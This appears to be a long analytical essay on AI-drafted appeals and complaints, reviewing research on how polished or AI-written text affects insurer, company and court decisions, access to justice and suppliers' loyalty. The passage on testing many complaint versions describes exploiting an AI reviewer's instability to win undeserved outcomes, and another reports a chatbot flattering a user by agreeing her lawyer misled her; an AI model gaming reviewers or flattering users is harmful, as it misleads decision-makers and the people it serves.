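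Data on why appeals succeed are rare, but the UK government publishes some for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. People who disagree with a decision can appeal to an independent tribunal, and the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2024) gives one reason for each decision the tribunals overturned.

| Reason for the reversal | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 (to September) |
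|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing new documents | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Convincing oral evidence | 75% | 43% | 37% |
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 36% | 56% |
| Other | 4% | 13% | 6% |

Oral evidence often adds facts, but the claimant has to give it in person. An AI advocate could help someone prepare for the hearing, though a written draft would not replace their testimony. Better argument could explain much of the 56%, but so could a tribunal that judges the same file more generously than the department does, whatever the claimant writes. New documents may have become rarer partly because the department now gives its staff more time to ask claimants for evidence before deciding. Most US insurance appeals take place on paper, so documents probably count for more there.

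A good medical argument depends on evidence that the advocate can find but not create. *Factors affecting decisions of an HMO Drug Exemptions Committee* covers 335 requests for drugs that were not on a health insurer's standard list. The committee approved 84% of them. Strong evidence for the drug multiplied the odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal) by about 41, with a plausible range of 7 to 237. A cost above the insurer's limit cut the odds to about a hundredth of what they would otherwise have been. An advocate can cite the best trial available, but it can do little if there is no good trial or the price is too high.

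Coverage rules can also exclude a drug, however well the appeal is written. By 2025, about half of the unsuccessful Medicare appeals in *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* concerned GLP-1 drugs that doctors had prescribed for unapproved uses. In July 2026, Medicare began a temporary programme that covers these drugs for people with a body mass index of at least 35, and for some people below that. The programme may prevent many denials that no appeal letter could have reversed.

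Correcting some errors is partly a matter of argument and partly a matter of presentation. In many of the wrong denials that federal inspectors found in Medicare Advantage, the insurer said information was missing when it was already in the case file, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary. An advocate could get such a denial reversed by writing "the X-ray report is on page 14", without adding any new facts. Few people would object to presentation changing a decision in this way.

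### A million complaints about financial companies

The largest test of AI drafting, *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), analysed 1,134,512 complaints about financial companies made to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) between March 2015 and March 2024. The company must respond to each complaint, but it decides whether to offer money, another remedy such as a correction, or only an explanation, much as an insurer decides an internal appeal against its own decision.

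Shin and colleagues ran the complaints through a commercial AI detector. They called a complaint "likely AI" if the detector's estimated probability of AI writing was 99% or more, and "likely human" if it was 5% or less. The likely-AI share was close to zero before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached 9.8% by March 2024. A second detector agreed with the first on 94.1% of the complaints compared.

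Among the 244,407 complaints in the two groups after ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief in 49.3% of the likely-AI cases and 39.9% of the likely-human ones. This gap does not by itself show that AI helped, because people who use AI may complain about different things, keep better records or be more persistent.

People weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so Shin and colleagues looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that make people more likely to use AI but have no other connection with whether they get relief. The first was the share of households in a complainant's zip code with internet access, which makes it possible to use ChatGPT. The second was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, which gives them a reason to use it. Both figures predate ChatGPT, and both predicted who would use AI.

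Shin and colleagues estimated that using AI raises a complainant's chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). They worked backwards from differences in overall relief rates between areas with different levels of AI use. If the estimate is right, an area where 10% of complainants use AI should have an overall relief rate about a third of a point higher than an otherwise identical area where 5% do (0.05 × 6.9).

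The estimate is probably lower than the raw gap because AI users differed in what they complained about and when. But adjusting for selection suggested that people inclined to use AI were less likely than others to get relief without it, which by itself would make the raw gap understate AI's effect.

### How the estimate could be wrong

The method assumes that internet access and language affect relief only through the use of AI. This assumption, called the exclusion restriction, cannot be proved directly. Shin and colleagues argue that complaint handlers work from the written complaint and are unlikely to look up statistics about a zip code. They also controlled for local income, education and employment. Finally, they checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT's release, when internet access and language could not have affected relief through its use, and found that neither predicted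 relief.

That check is reassuring about the years before 2022, but it cannot detect later changes. If banks improved their Spanish-language service in 2023, relief could have risen in the same areas where more people were using ChatGPT, and the estimated effect of AI would include that increase. AI may also have led new people to complain, with stronger or weaker cases than those of earlier complainants, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their complaint data cannot fully account for this.

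The estimate is also surprisingly precise. A difference of a third of a point between areas would normally leave a lot of uncertainty, even with 244,407 complaints. The result is nearly identical whether Shin and colleagues use one instrument, the other or both. Both instruments may be sound, or the result may depend more on the mathematical form of the model than on the instruments.

The 6.9 points may also not all come from presentation. Shin and colleagues compared complaints with similar content by controlling for a numerical summary of each complaint's meaning. But that summary might barely change when someone adds the date of a phone call or the name of a law, and a chatbot may have prompted people to include such details. If so, some of the estimated effect comes from better facts and arguments, which would strengthen the case for AI advocates but weaken the evidence for a presentation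 effect.

Shin, Kim and Shin (2025) conceded in an earlier version of the paper that instruments cannot capture every unobserved difference between people, so they also ran experiments.

### The same complaint in better prose

In the first two experiments, Shin and colleagues took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT edit each one for clarity, coherence or professionalism. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company. Each read five complaints about different problems, some edited and some not, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money.

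The edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher among 301 members of the public and 0.32 points higher among 303 graduates who had worked in finance. A third experiment, with 406 people who had also worked in finance, used 50 new pairs of complaints in which the edited versions were no longer than the originals. The effect fell to 0.17 points but remained statistically significant. Length may explain part of the effect in the first two experiments, though the complaints were also different.

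In a pilot study, participants rated complaints that had actually won money 0.53 points higher than complaints that had not. The edits in the first experiment raised ratings by more than half of that difference, and the edits in the third experiment raised them by about a third of it.

The experiments are better evidence than the complaint data that presentation alone matters, but their participants made hypothetical decisions, with no real money at stake and no account records to check. They may therefore have relied on the writing more than a real handler would, such as an insurance reviewer who has a medical file and written coverage criteria. The complaint data do involve real decisions, and together the two kinds of evidence make it likely that polished writing helps at least somewhat when a person reads the complaint. They are weaker evidence about courts, where rules of pleading and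 an opposing lawyer can matter more than style.

Both also describe an early period. In 2023 a well-organised complaint might have stood out, and probably few companies were screening for AI. Shin and colleagues warn that companies might later discount complaints that look machine-written. Reviewers will also learn less about a writer's effort from polished prose once everyone can produce it.

### When a machine decides

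Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 complaints from the same CFPB database. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, which imitated people of different ages, education, social status and kinds of neighbourhood, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two were language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy instead of writing an answer.

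| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two versions of a complaint get different decisions about money | 3.8% | 6.3% | 2.6–3.3% |
| Complaints whose 36 versions do not all get the same decision about money | 14.6% | 22.9% | 10.0–12.6% |
| Effect of changing key facts, compared with the largest average gap between styles | 49 times | 387 times | 75 times |

Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better on average, but the share of complaints that won money never differed by more than half a percentage point between styles. To test the effect of facts, Priest had a model write two versions of 200 of the complaints. The first added a documented bank error with a financial loss, and the second recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often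 for the first version than for the second.

On these figures, someone appealing to an automated system should look for the document that proves the error before working on tone. But the ratios, which range from 49 to 387, exaggerate how little wording matters. They compare a drastic change of fact with the average difference between styles, and in an average, a rewrite's benefit to one person can offset its harm to another. The figure of 387 is so high partly because GPT-5-mini's average gaps were tiny, yet GPT-5-mini changed its decision more often than any other system when the wording changed.

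Wording matters a good deal for someone with a borderline case. The rates of 2.6% to 6.3% look larger when compared with the small share of complaints that won money. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of the versions. If its decisions on two versions of the same complaint differ 3.8% of the time, at least one version wins in about 10.5% of pairs (8.6 + 3.8 ÷ 2). In more than a third of those pairs, only one version wins. For GPT-5-mini, the share is 43%.

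An advocate can't easily take advantage of this, because most of the variation follows no useful pattern. In Jev's results, the imitated writer's age, education and status explained about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. The choice of rewriting model explained 47%, and most of the rest came from the particular paraphrase, the order of the options and random noise. When Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the complaints in one plain, polite style, the system's average gaps by education and social status fell by about 90%. But individual decisions did not become measurably more stable, and two of Jev's gaps reversed.

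Testing many versions of a complaint would be more effective than refining one. At least 22.9% of complaints had some version for which GPT-5-mini awarded money, twice the average rate of 11.4%. A vendor with access to the insurer's model, or a close copy, could search for the winning version. This would exploit a flaw in the reviewer without strengthening the patient's case.

### How far the machine results go

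Language models wrote all 36 complaint versions that Priest compared, so even the "high school" versions were probably more orderly than much of what real people send. The small gaps between versions therefore don't rule out a larger benefit from replacing a person's own confused letter with a clear one. Priest also did not test writing by people who speak English as a second language, and the records do not show which complaints deserved money.

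The rewrites also sometimes changed the facts. One AI auditor found a material change in 3.3% of them and another in 11.7%, and the two often disagreed about which rewrites had changed. The instability was almost as common among rewrites that passed the check, so altered facts probably do not explain most of it. An appellant who asks a chatbot only to improve the wording should still check that it has not changed an amount or made a guess sound certain.

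Other research suggests that AI reviewers do favour AI-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Żatuchin did not detect any extra preference for a model's own text, which suggests that patients don't need to guess which model their insurer uses. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models prefer résumés they wrote to equivalent human ones, but that could partly reflect the same general preference for AI writing.

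In a hiring experiment, the choice of writing model mattered less when evaluators saw more than the letter. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of those models score them out of 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, the most favored model's letters scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the candidates' CVs, the biggest advantage was 0.12 points. Even so, in the worst combination of models, about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model had written their letter. The small models that people can run free on a laptop ranked last as writers.

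An insurer's software would normally have the patient's medical records as well as the letter, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide. Appeals are also less competitive than job applications, since approving one patient's appeal need not mean denying another's.

A person who uses AI to help review a case may be affected even less. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) looked at reviews of scientific papers. Fully automated reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about 0.63 points higher than human reviewers did. In real reviews by people who had used AI, the difference was only 0.10 points. Much of the apparent favouritism was leniency towards weak papers, which were more often AI-assisted. Since a person generally has to decide an internal insurance appeal, human review with AI help may be closer to what patients face than Priest's fully automated arrangement.

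### Two appellants with identical facts

Suppose Ruth and Dan have the same insurance plan, knee injury and medical records, and their insurer refuses both of them an MRI scan. Ruth uses an AI advocate, while Dan writes his own appeal in his second language. Both letters contain every relevant fact. The reviewer approves 47% of appeals like Ruth's and 40% of appeals like Dan's, roughly the difference that Shin and colleagues estimated for complaints.

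If the plan covers the scan, Ruth and Dan should both always win. The advocate has protected Ruth from part of an injustice that Dan still faces. People with a good education, or a relative who writes well, had this protection long before ChatGPT, and it is hard to see why Ruth should give it up because Dan lacks it. Taking away her advocate would make them equal only by making her more likely to lose a scan she is owed.

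If the plan does *not* cover the scan, the advocate has helped Ruth get something she is not entitled to, and other people in the plan pay for it. This could be the more common case, since the inspectors estimated that only 13% of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization denials were wrong. If polish raised everyone's chance of winning by seven percentage points, polishing the appeals of 100 randomly chosen denials would lead to about one extra correct reversal and six extra mistaken ones.

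Real appeals are not a random sample, and polish may not help everyone equally. Clear writing can make decisions more accurate by helping a reviewer see whether a case is strong or weak. A professional tone might instead make the reviewer trust the writer more regardless of the case, which would reward something irrelevant. Shin and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. In their first experiment, editing for professionalism had the largest effect (0.38 points, compared with 0.26 for clarity), but the differences were small, and each kind of edit improved all three qualities. It is therefore impossible to tell from their data how much of the effect comes from readers understanding the case better.

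Polishing a letter can also remove relevant information. Priest's standardised complaints were more formal and less emotional than the versions they replaced, and distress can signal that a customer is vulnerable and needs different treatment. If Dan's letter is clumsy but makes it obvious that he can no longer climb his stairs, a careful reviewer may learn more from it than from Ruth's.

The unfairness comes mainly from how the reviewer reads the letters, so Ruth's advocate cannot remove it. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators audit companies to check that complaints with similar facts get similar treatment. If software makes the decision, an auditor could submit Dan's facts in both versions and see whether the answer changes. If people make it, the auditor would have to give the two versions to different reviewers and repeat the test many times, because one pair of decisions could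 differ by chance.

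## Who files with AI help and what they obtain

An AI advocate like Ruth's helps only the people who have one. Premise 4 of the argument, that AI advocates reach the people who need them, can be judged by access to a procedure or by access to a remedy. People have access to a procedure if they can file an appeal or a lawsuit, and to a remedy if filing gives them a realistic chance of getting a wrong decision corrected. An AI system that writes a passable document for almost nothing clearly improves access to the procedure, but whether people get a remedy still depends on the case and on whoever decides it.

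The best measurements come from US federal courts, which record who has a lawyer and how each case ends. Most people who sue there without a lawyer are starting new disputes, for example over discrimination or consumer credit, rather than appealing automated decisions. Their cases still show what happens when many people can suddenly write legal documents by themselves.

### The rise in self-represented lawsuits

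Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of the cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was 11.4% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The annual number of cases involving someone without a lawyer grew from an average of about 23,200 to 41,490.

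Almost all the growth came from people who chose to sue. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly less common. Filings by people with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise not have sued. The growth has continued since. Law360 reports that self-represented filings in New Jersey's federal court were more than 80% above the 2024 level in the first 11 months of 2026, and that such filings make up nearly a third of the year's civil cases in the District of Columbia.

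To look for AI-written text directly, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They took 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The sample includes complaints that lawyers wrote, so the 18% is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. Self-represented people are also underrepresented in the sample, because it came from an archive to which mainly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true figure for all complaints is higher.

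The new cases also bring more paperwork. Courts log each motion, response and order as a docket entry. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before ChatGPT. Most of that increase came from growth in the number of cases, while entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3.

### What the plaintiffs obtained

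Shah and Levy also compared how self-represented cases ended, counting only those that finished within 180 days so that old and new cases had the same time to finish.

| Outcome of self-represented cases | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The odds barely changed. That is a little surprising, because lower costs should bring in weaker cases, as in the earlier example of patients deciding whether to appeal. Perhaps better drafting made up for this, or these four categories are too broad to show a decline in quality.

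If more people file and the odds of success stay the same, more people obtain a remedy. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Shah and Levy do not report what the settlements were worth, and some may have been token payments, but more people are probably getting something. Dismissals also rose, from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500. Many of those plaintiffs will have paid the $405 filing fee and spent weeks on the case without obtaining a remedy, although some people value being heard even if they lose.

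Shah and Levy's outcome data cover all self-represented plaintiffs, whether or not they used AI. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, tried to separate the two groups using 12,842 self-represented complaints from civil rights cases and "other statutory" cases, a broad category of claims under federal laws. The study flagged complaints as AI-like based on three features: sentences of similar length, many words typical of chatbots, and a varied vocabulary. The main comparisons used complaints written freely rather than on a court's standard form.

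The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the unflagged ones. A larger share also came from people new to the sample (79.4% against 70.2%), so AI isn't just helping a few habitual litigants sue more often. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged ones. Nearly 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered the complaint, compared with 39% of the others.

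Plaintiffs with flagged complaints did not win more often either. Among cases with a clear judgment, they won 6.4% (three of 47), compared with 8.4% for other plaintiffs. That sample is far too small to show a difference in either direction.

### Why polished complaints fail

A federal complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI instead supplies more citations, which can't make up for missing facts. A judge in Washington state told Law360 that she would prefer a two- or three-page story explaining who the person is, what they want and why they should get it. Another judge said that plaintiffs sometimes file AI-written replies that explain why the court should dismiss their case, because they can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

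The people who use AI may also have weaker cases. A chatbot makes filing easier, and its answers tend to support the user's view, so the user may overestimate their chances. Someone who consults a lawyer first might learn that the deadline has passed and decide not to file.

But part of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. Cohen-Sasson could count only cases that had ended, and the flagged cases are newer on average because the share of flagged complaints grew steadily from 2023 to 2025. A lawsuit filed in mid-2025 is counted if a judge dismissed it after two months, but not if it settles in 2027. This makes the flagged group look worse even if both groups eventually do equally well. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending recent cases could distort the results.

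The flag also detects conspicuous AI writing better than it detects AI use. It would probably miss someone who asks a chatbot which facts matter and then writes the complaint in their own words, and that person may be a more careful user than one who pastes in the whole draft. It also caught some complaints from before ChatGPT. The study is therefore good evidence that complaints in the style of a chatbot do not do better in court, but much weaker evidence that using AI damages a case.

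*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, found about 20 favourable stories for every unfavourable one among posts that described a clear result. These are users' own accounts, and the study did not check what happened. People who win have more reason to post, and many of the disputes may have ended with a letter long before court. Even among these stories, success was less common when the other side had more legal representation.

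### How much of the rise is due to AI

Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise in lawsuits. Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group without it.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners as a comparison group. Prisoners sue in the same courts, usually without a lawyer, and presumably have little access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoner petitions between 2022 and 2025, or by 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. The non-prisoner share itself rose by 5.2 points, so part of the 6.6-point relative increase comes from a small fall in self-representation among prisoners.

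The relative rise was 0.3 points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025, which roughly follows the growth of ChatGPT's audience. The comparison also rules out causes that affected both groups in a district equally, such as a change in how clerks record cases, but not causes that affected only people outside prison. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the exact cause. All three work for micro1, a company that produces some of the legal AI benchmarks cited in their paper, but their court results come from public records and do not depend on those benchmarks.

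Jason Tashea, a fellow at Georgetown, proposes two such causes in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. One is economic hardship, because people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. He notes that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT.

The debt explanation fits the data badly, because people sued over debts are defendants and the recent growth is among plaintiffs. Hardship could still produce more plaintiffs without lawyers, for instance in foreclosure disputes. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the sources disagree. Tashea puts the self-represented share at 14% in 2012, but it never exceeded 12.1% between 2005 and 2022 in Zhang and colleagues' series. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that filings rose nearly 13% between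 2007 and 2013. The sources may count different cases, since a single mass lawsuit can add many thousands of filings. Even a 42% rise would be only about half as large as the recent one.

Tashea's other proposed cause is reduced federal enforcement. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. People these agencies once protected may now have to bring their own lawsuits. This could explain some of the jump in 2025, especially in civil rights cases, but not the rise in 2024.

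The critique also questions the AI detector. In Shah and Levy's test, it wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, but lawyers probably wrote most of those. The result is weaker evidence of how it handles complaints by people who speak English as a second language, whose writing some detectors wrongly flag. On the other hand, detectors often miss AI text that someone has reworded, which would make the 18% too low.

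AI probably caused a good part of the increase. No other explanation fits both the timing and the growing share of AI text as well. But as Tashea told Law360 Pulse, nobody has shown how many of these lawsuits would not have been filed without AI.

### The cases most like appeals

The growth was far from even, and it was weakest in the cases that most resemble an appeal against a refusal. Zhang and colleagues give the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer in each type of case:

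| Type of case | 2010–2022 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other statutory | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Labour | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

In a social security case, a person asks a judge to review an agency's benefits decision. Lawsuits over denied employer health coverage, which court statistics count under labour, are similar. In both, the plaintiff usually has to find a mistake in a file that someone else compiled. A civil rights plaintiff mainly has to tell their own story, which is easier to do with a chatbot.

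Social security claimants can also get help from human representatives. The law caps the representatives' fees, which usually come out of back payments if the claim succeeds. These arrangements existed long before ChatGPT, so they don't by themselves explain why self-representation fell. Still, the figures suggest that people who can afford a human representative don't give one up for a chatbot. Like Sheer Health's percentage fee, a fee taken from back payments would not help a patient who wants approval for a scan.

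Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and a plaintiff fills in a one-page form. AI seems to bring in new filers mainly where the difficulty of writing had kept people from filing.

The closest example to an AI-assisted challenge to an agency comes from Vermont's federal court, where self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Nearly all of the growth came from immigrants asking a judge to make the immigration agency decide their long-delayed applications. Guides on Reddit advised them to draft the petition with Microsoft's free Copilot, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, and file in Vermont because its court was fast. The petition requires little more than what the person applied for and how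 long they have waited. Even if it succeeds, the agency can still refuse the application.

An internal insurance appeal is much easier to pursue than a federal lawsuit. The patient pays no filing fee, faces no opposing lawyer and does not have to meet a court's pleading rules. Marketplace insurers reverse about a third of the denials that people appeal, whereas self-represented plaintiffs win fewer than one case in 100 and settle about a quarter. Getting more people to file could therefore do much more good in insurance than it has in court. But citation-heavy appeals would probably disappoint, as citation-heavy complaints have in court, because an insurer's reviewer also needs the facts of the case more than a long list of authorities.

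### Who is left out

People without lawyers are not always poor. Law360 Pulse describes Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google who contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities for racial discrimination in his son's applications. Some did not want to take on such well-funded opponents. Zhong and his son then used AI to write the complaints themselves, and by August 2026 they had partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits dismissed. Zhong speaks English as a second language and calls AI "a game changer". Most people refused by an insurer lack his technical skills.

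Court fee waivers give a rough measure of how many poor people file. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it. But the average number of cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, so the number of poor plaintiffs probably rose too. If the waiver rates apply to all of these cases, filings with a waiver rose 31%, from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, while filings without one rose 72%.

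The same could happen with insurance appeals. Suppose insurers refuse claims from 100 patients who have good internet access and a helpful doctor, and from 100 who have neither. AI advocates raise the number of appeals from 20 to 50 in the first group and from 5 to 10 in the second. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them grows from 15 appeals to 40.

Even people who have the technology can find online help hard to use. Tashea (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*, reviews research showing that limited digital or language skills keep people from using it. When courts moved hearings online during the pandemic, fewer people missed them, but people without lawyers found the process harder to follow.

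AI may lower the language barrier more than any other. Earlier research on financial complaints found heavier AI use in areas where more people speak a language other than English at home. A patient can explain the problem in Spanish and receive a letter in English, but if they can't read the letter, they have to trust it or ask the same system to translate it back.

Missing records are harder to overcome. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that legal benchmarks overstate what AI can do for self-represented people, because they give it much poorer information than a lawyer would. A patient who has changed doctors three times may not know who holds the test result that would win the appeal. Requesting it can take several calls during office hours, which is difficult for someone who loses pay for time away from work.

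### Free tools, paid tools and human help

Free specialised tools last only as long as somebody funds them. In May 2023 Frank Bold, a Czech legal group, opened a free GPT-4 service that answered the public's legal questions. It was offline by December 2024, according to *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025).

Some patients can't afford paid tools, even at Claimable's price of $50. One compromise, suggested by the Vermont petitions, is for free software to write the draft and for the person to pay a lawyer only to check it. This works best for standard cases, which a lawyer can check quickly. A patient with an unusual disease would need a longer, more expensive review.

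Legal aid organisations, which give free legal help to people on low incomes, can reach some people whom software misses. An adviser can interview a client who has no computer, notice that a document is missing and phone the clinic. But there are too few advisers to help everyone who asks. *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* (Glover, 2025) reports that organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder of legal aid, turn away at least half of the requests they receive, and more than 60% in Boston.

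Many legal aid professionals already use AI to save time. *Access to Justice AI landscape*, a survey by Everlaw, which sells software to lawyers, found that 74% use AI in their work, though only 40% of those use it at least weekly.

In a field trial reported in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people in legal aid up to two months of access to paid AI tools. Afterwards, 90% said they had become more productive, and 75% intended to keep using the tools. Participants mostly used them for low-risk tasks such as summarising documents, writing first drafts and translating legal language into plain English.

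Chien and Kim also gave a randomly chosen part of the group extra support, including office hours and examples from colleagues, and these participants did significantly better on a range of measures. Before the trial, women were much less likely than men to use the tools, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Training and support may therefore matter as much as a free subscription, which is probably true for patients as well. Everyone in the trial had AI, so the random assignment tested only the support. The main results are also the staff's own impressions, so they don't establish that lawyers helped more clients or won more of their cases.

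Citizens Advice, a British charity that gives the public free advice, uses an AI system called Caddy to suggest answers to its advisers. A supervisor checks each answer. Clients always speak to a human, so they need no computer and do not have to judge a draft, but the charity can help only as many people as its advisers and supervisors have time for. According to Stanford Law School, the charity tested Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks, measuring accuracy, time saved and advisers' opinions. American states could adopt the same arrangement in their Consumer Assistance Programs for patients.

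Few evaluations of these services follow people to the end of their case. Tashea's research review found that providers often count users or website visits instead. If a tool helps with one step, such as writing a letter, its provider may never learn what happened next. Randomised trials are also slow and expensive.

Some trials now under way should give better evidence on outcomes. In the UK, the Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a housing chatbot that gives tailored advice and drafts letters to landlords or the local council. The trial will measure whether fewer people need the council's help with homelessness. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) is a registered trial with tenants facing eviction in Los Angeles. It will record whether they file an answer to the landlord's lawsuit and whether the court orders them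 out.

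## Loyalty to the appellant

Premise 4 requires an AI advocate to serve appellants' interests as well as reach them. A lawyer who takes a case has a legal duty to serve the client's interests, but a company that supplies appeal letters usually does not. As long as it doesn't mislead its customers, it can often put its own interests first.

### What loyalty means

A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to act in another person's interest without letting one's own or a third party's interest interfere. Lawyers, trustees and others who owe this duty are called fiduciaries. The people they serve have to rely on them and usually can't tell honest advice from self-serving advice.

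*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, takes the details of the duty of loyalty from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of US law on acting for someone else. The person acting may not collect secret commissions or use the client's information for other purposes, and may serve several clients at once only if all of them give informed consent. This duty can be broken even if the client loses nothing. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), gives the example of a lawyer who trades stocks on what a client told them.

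Loyalty is separate from competence, which agency law treats as a duty of care. An advocate that mistakenly cites a trial of the wrong drug is incompetent but not disloyal. A supplier that secretly sells the patient's diagnosis is disloyal, even if its advocate writes an excellent letter. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which is working with Consumer Reports on "loyal agents", makes much the same distinction.

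Obedience means following the client's lawful instructions. An advocate could follow every instruction and still be disloyal, for instance by never mentioning a free service that would help the client more than the paid one sold by the advocate's supplier.

General helpfulness also differs from loyalty, because a helpful chatbot helps whoever is typing. It would draft an insurer's denial as readily as a patient's appeal. It may also try too hard to please. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a chatbot that looked after its users' interests would sometimes tell them they were mistaken, even if they liked the chatbot less for it. If the insurer's account is right, ChatGPT served Graciela Dela Torre badly when it pleased her by agreeing that her lawyer was misleading her.

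A loyal advocate must still be honest with the reviewer, which limits what it may do for the client. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may not lie to a court or an opponent, but they generally don't have to volunteer facts that help the other side.

### One client or several

Many people who help with appeals serve other interests besides the patient's. A hospital's billing office, for example, wants the insurer to cover the patient's treatment, but it also wants the hospital to be paid. These aims usually coincide, but the office has little reason to tell a patient that the hospital would write off the bill if asked.

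The strictest fiduciary rules require the fiduciary to serve *only* the client's interest. A trustee who buys property from the trust can generally be made to undo the sale, even if the price was fair. Looser rules let an adviser have a stake in the outcome as long as the advice is still best for the client. One advantage of the strict rules for appeals is that a patient would not have to prove that a conflict of interest changed the advice. However, they also forbid some harmless arrangements.

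The interests of a supplier's other clients can also conflict with the appellant's. A supplier handling thousands of appeals against one insurer might want to hold out in a promising case to benefit its other users. A loyal supplier would have to put the current client first, as the public defenders did when they accepted good plea deals.

Loyalty also complicates the hope that suppliers could learn from thousands of appeals and give each patient the knowledge of a repeat player. In the view of Genasci Smith and colleagues, a lawyer may not use one client's information to benefit another, and a supplier should have to get users' informed consent before training a model on their data. Many patients might consent if asked.

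### Who could owe the duty

Software cannot owe a legal duty at present. It cannot make a contract or pay damages, and threatening it with punishment has no effect. Developers can train a model to behave loyally, which is worth doing, but a patient it misled would still need somebody to hold responsible.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, uses the example of LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose software pitches manuscripts to publishers. The writer's legal relationship is with the agency. Someone who asks ChatGPT to find cheap flights has no agency relationship, because the software does not deal with anyone else on their behalf. Claimable resembles LitAI because it sends the appeal to the insurer, while a chatbot that drafts a letter for the patient to post is closer to the flight search.

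Even for a service like Claimable, a court might not find a duty of loyalty under existing law. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that under agency law the client is supposed to control the agent directly, which users of AI systems rarely do, so they think a new statute or regulation is necessary. Suppliers can also narrow any duties they have in their terms of service, unless a statute forbids it.

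### Several masters

An AI advocate follows instructions from several parties. The developer, which trained the model, decides in advance what the model will refuse to do. The deployer, which built the appeal tool, adds standing instructions that the patient usually doesn't see. The patient's request comes last, and developers generally design models to follow earlier instructions over later ones when they conflict.

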